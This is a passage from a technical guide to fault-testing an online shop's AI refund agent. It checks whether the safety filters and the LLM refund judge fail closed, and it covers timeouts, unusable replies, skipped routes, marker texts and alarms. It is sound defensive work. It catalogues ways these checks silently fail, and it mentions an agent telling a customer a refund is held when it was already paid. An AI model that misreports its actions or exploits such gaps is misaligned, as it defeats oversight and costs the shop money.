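| Result ignored | It returns "block" on a harmless claim | The program discards the cleaned text and passes on the original | Block, with the verdict or the mismatch in the log |

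The earlier pseudocode would fail the partial check, because an "allow" for half a message still equals ALLOW. The function that runs the filter has to return "no verdict" unless the filter has read the whole text. For the rewrite steps, the program needs a record that each step ran on the whole text, and it has to compare the fingerprint of each step's output with that of the text the next step receives.

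Each case should use a harmless claim that the chain normally allows. The tester runs it once without a fault and confirms that the refund goes through, then runs it again with the fault. Without the first run, a broken test system that blocks everything would pass all 100 cases.

The fault also has to outlast any retries. If the judge fails once and a retry succeeds, the shop should pay the refund, so a payment after a brief fault isn't evidence of failing open. The 100 cases therefore need permanent faults that also affect retries and standbys. A few separate tests should use temporary faults to check that the chain recovers and gets a real verdict. The fault injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) can make a fault permanent, temporary or intermittent.

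Some injected faults have no effect because the program never reaches them. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares two ways of choosing faults for the cloud software OpenStack, the program reached the fault in 77 of 79 runs with one method and 39 of 43 with the other. The log should therefore record whether the fault occurred. Marking each injected fault also keeps staff from mistaking it for a real outage. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) labels the affected step in the record of the run.

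The shop should test at least one hundred cases, because a reply can be unusable in many ways. The injector in *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) replaces a tool's reply with four kinds of empty or incomplete content, all with status 200, so the program receives no error. The shop's cases should include an empty reply, a missing decision field, an unknown value such as "probably fine" and a reply cut off in the middle.

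Yuan and colleagues suggest working backwards as well, by finding each error handler in the code and writing a test that reaches it. They also built a simple program, Aspirator, that searches code for handlers that are empty, only log the error, or contain notes such as "TODO". It found 121 new bugs in nine systems, along with 379 doubtful practices. One handler in HBase was empty except for the comment "Will never happen", although a number that grew too large could have caused the error. (Aspirator also found five empty handlers in its own code.)

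### One case in full

One test covers the case where the refund judge doesn't answer a call from the website chat. The tester runs it in a copy of the shop's system with a test version of the payment system. A stand-in server replaces both the judge and its standby, accepting every call but never replying.

The tester sends a claim for 60 dollars for a blender that arrived broken. On the first run, with the real judge, the test payment system records a refund of 60 dollars. On the second, the stand-in lets the judge's 8 seconds run out, including the time for the retry and the standby. The program should then hold the refund, give the customer a refund number and a date for an answer, and write an entry like this:

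```
request         test-0417
route           website chat
filter          refund judge
result          NO_VERDICT
written by      error handler
cause           timeout
attempts        judge, judge retry, standby
decision        BLOCK
refund status   held
payment calls   0
injected fault  judge-no-answer
```

If the chain fails open, the test payment system records a refund of 60 dollars. The log may show an "allow" written by the error handler, or no entry for the judge. The test should check the payment record rather than rely on the agent's message, because a model can tell a customer that a refund is on hold when the program has already paid it.

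To make the case more useful, the tester can have the stand-in send an "allow" after the deadline, which should leave the refund on hold. The tester can also ask the agent where another parcel is while the judge is down. If the agent can't answer, the error handler has shut down too much. Among the faulty handlers that Liu and colleagues studied, 35% ignored the error and another 35% overreacted to it.

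### Checks on the live service

Tests on a copy of the service can't show that the live one has the same settings, so the shop needs three checks that run all the time.

The first test uses marker texts, harmless strings that a filter must always block. Each filter needs its own marker that the other filters allow. Otherwise, the pattern rules would stop every marker before it reached the classifier. For the pattern rules, the marker can be a random code on the list of forbidden phrases. You can't simply add a rule to a classifier, so its marker has to be a sentence that reliably scores above the threshold. The judge's policy can include an instruction to block any claim containing a certain code. The test puts that code in a proposed refund of one cent to an account that the shop owns.

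A fail-closed chain also blocks the marker when the filter is down, so the alarm should go off unless the log shows a block verdict from the right filter. Some markers should be placed at the end of a long message to catch a filter that reads only the beginning. If the shop sends the judge's marker every five minutes, it runs 288 tests a day. If the judge failed on 3% of calls and the chain were fail-open, about nine markers a day would get through.

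The second check is an alarm on the share of requests without a verdict, measured separately for each filter and route. Chen, Yan and colleagues describe a Microsoft monitor that raises a serious incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. The shop's judge could fail on 3% of calls for months without triggering it, so the shop should base the limit on each filter's normal rate. If the judge receives 1,000 claims a day and normally gives no verdict on 0.1% of them, two missing verdicts in the same hour should happen by chance only about once in seven weeks, so two are enough for an alarm. The shop should also look into several missing verdicts from one customer, who may have found a way to make the judge fail.

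The shop can't rely on people to report the problem instead. At Microsoft, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services, but a customer whose false claim went through unchecked has no reason to complain.

The third check looks for filters that never ran. The shop compares the number of verdicts recorded for each required filter with an outside total. The payment system supplies the total for refunds, and the model supplier's usage records can supply it for messages. An agent may call the model several times for one message, so the shop has to count distinct messages rather than calls.

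The comparison should count only "allow" verdicts. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds, but 50 of them come from the phone app, which skips the judge after an update. If the judge allows the other 950 and blocks 50 other claims, it records 1,000 verdicts, the same as the number of refunds. Counting only the 950 "allow" verdicts shows that 50 refunds were paid without the judge's approval. The check also needs its own copy of the list of required filters. Otherwise, someone who removes a filter from the program's list by mistake would also remove it from the count.

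### What a clean result proves

If a fault occurs with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 3,000 random trials without a fault, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

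What that figure means depends on what the shop sampled. If it picks 3,000 of last month's refunds at random and finds an "allow" verdict from the judge for each, then at most about 0.1% of that month's refunds went out without a verdict to allow them. This gives very little evidence about how the chain behaves when the judge fails, because the judge was probably working when nearly all of those claims came in. To get the same bound from real traffic on how often a refund goes out when the judge fails, the shop would need 3,000 real failures. At one failure a day, that would take more than eight years.

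Sending a marker text every five minutes gives 3,000 trials in under 11 days, but the trials aren't fully independent. Consecutive markers may hit the same outage, so the true bound is looser than 3/n.

Injected faults cover failures that are too rare to wait for, but the bound doesn't apply to them because the tester chose them. So a hundred clean cases don't show that fewer than 3% of real failures get through. Repeating each case 30 times wouldn't help much, since software often responds to the same fault in the same way every time. In the sample of Yuan and colleagues, 74% of failures always recurred when the same events happened in the same order. One clean run is often enough to show that the tested version of the chain blocks that fault on that route.

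The choice of faults also affects what the tests can find. On the same parts of OpenStack, faults written by language models caused more visible crashes, while faults generated from a fixed set of rules caused more silent data corruption. A team that only simulates crashed servers would probably miss that corruption.

Testing one fault at a time also misses failures that need a combination of events. Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of failures needed more than one event, but 90% needed no more than three. The events included starting a service in 58% of failures and a configuration change in 23%. The shop should therefore add a few tests that combine events, such as starting the agent while the judge is down, or changing the settings while the standby is in use.

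### Retesting after a change

A passing result applies only to the version tested. For example, Stoica and colleagues describe an upgrade after which ZooKeeper, a library that HBase depends on, returned a new type of temporary error. HBase's retry code failed to recognise it for more than a year. Changes in data format caused 21% of the bug-related incidents that Liu and colleagues studied. In one example, a service began returning status 404 instead of an empty list with status 200, which broke the programs that relied on it.

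The shop should rerun the relevant cases after each of these changes:

| Change | Cases to rerun first |
|---|---|
| New model behind the judge or classifier | Unusable answers, timeouts and that filter's marker |
| New prompt or policy for the judge | Unusable answers, partial checks and the judge's marker |
| New parser | Every version of an unusable answer |
| New setting, route or tool | Checks that never run and results that the program ignores, on all routes |
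| New version of a gateway or library | All 100 cases |

All 100 cases and their fault-free runs would take a little over an hour if every run lasted until the 20-second deadline, so the shop can run the full set every night. Nightly runs also catch changes that a supplier makes without notice. A fixed list of faults makes the results comparable. *ContinuityBench* (2026) fixes which failure occurs at which turn in each of its 150 conversations, so that two systems face identical conditions.

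A test can also pass only because of a default in someone else's software. *Safe by Accident* (2026) crashes programs written by language models under two configurations that differ only in a library's guarantee, to see whether the programs are safe without it. The shop can similarly run its test cases with the gateway's blocking default on, then off. If a refund goes through only in the second run, the chain relies on that default to block it. The shop should then set the option explicitly, or add its own check, in case an upgrade changes the default.

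### Checklist for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask to see evidence for each of these points, such as a test result or a log entry.

1. The list of routes accounts for every password and key that can call the model, the payment system or another tool.
2. Every step has a case for each kind of failure on each route, and every case has a run without the fault in which the refund goes through.
3. The tests read the payment record, not the agent's message.
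4. The injected faults also affect retries and standbys, and the log confirms that they occurred.
5. An empty list of required filters blocks every request.
6. No error handler in the chain is empty, only logs the error, or returns "allow".
7. When one filter fails, the parts of the service that don't need it still work.
8. Each filter has its own marker on each route, and the alarm requires a block verdict from that filter.
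9. Somebody has set off the no-verdict alarm on purpose, and the right person received it.
10. The daily count compares served requests with "allow" verdicts and uses its own list of required filters.
11. The emergency switch turns itself off on time, and can't switch off the refund judge.
12. The relevant cases have passed since the last change to a model, prompt, parser, setting or library.
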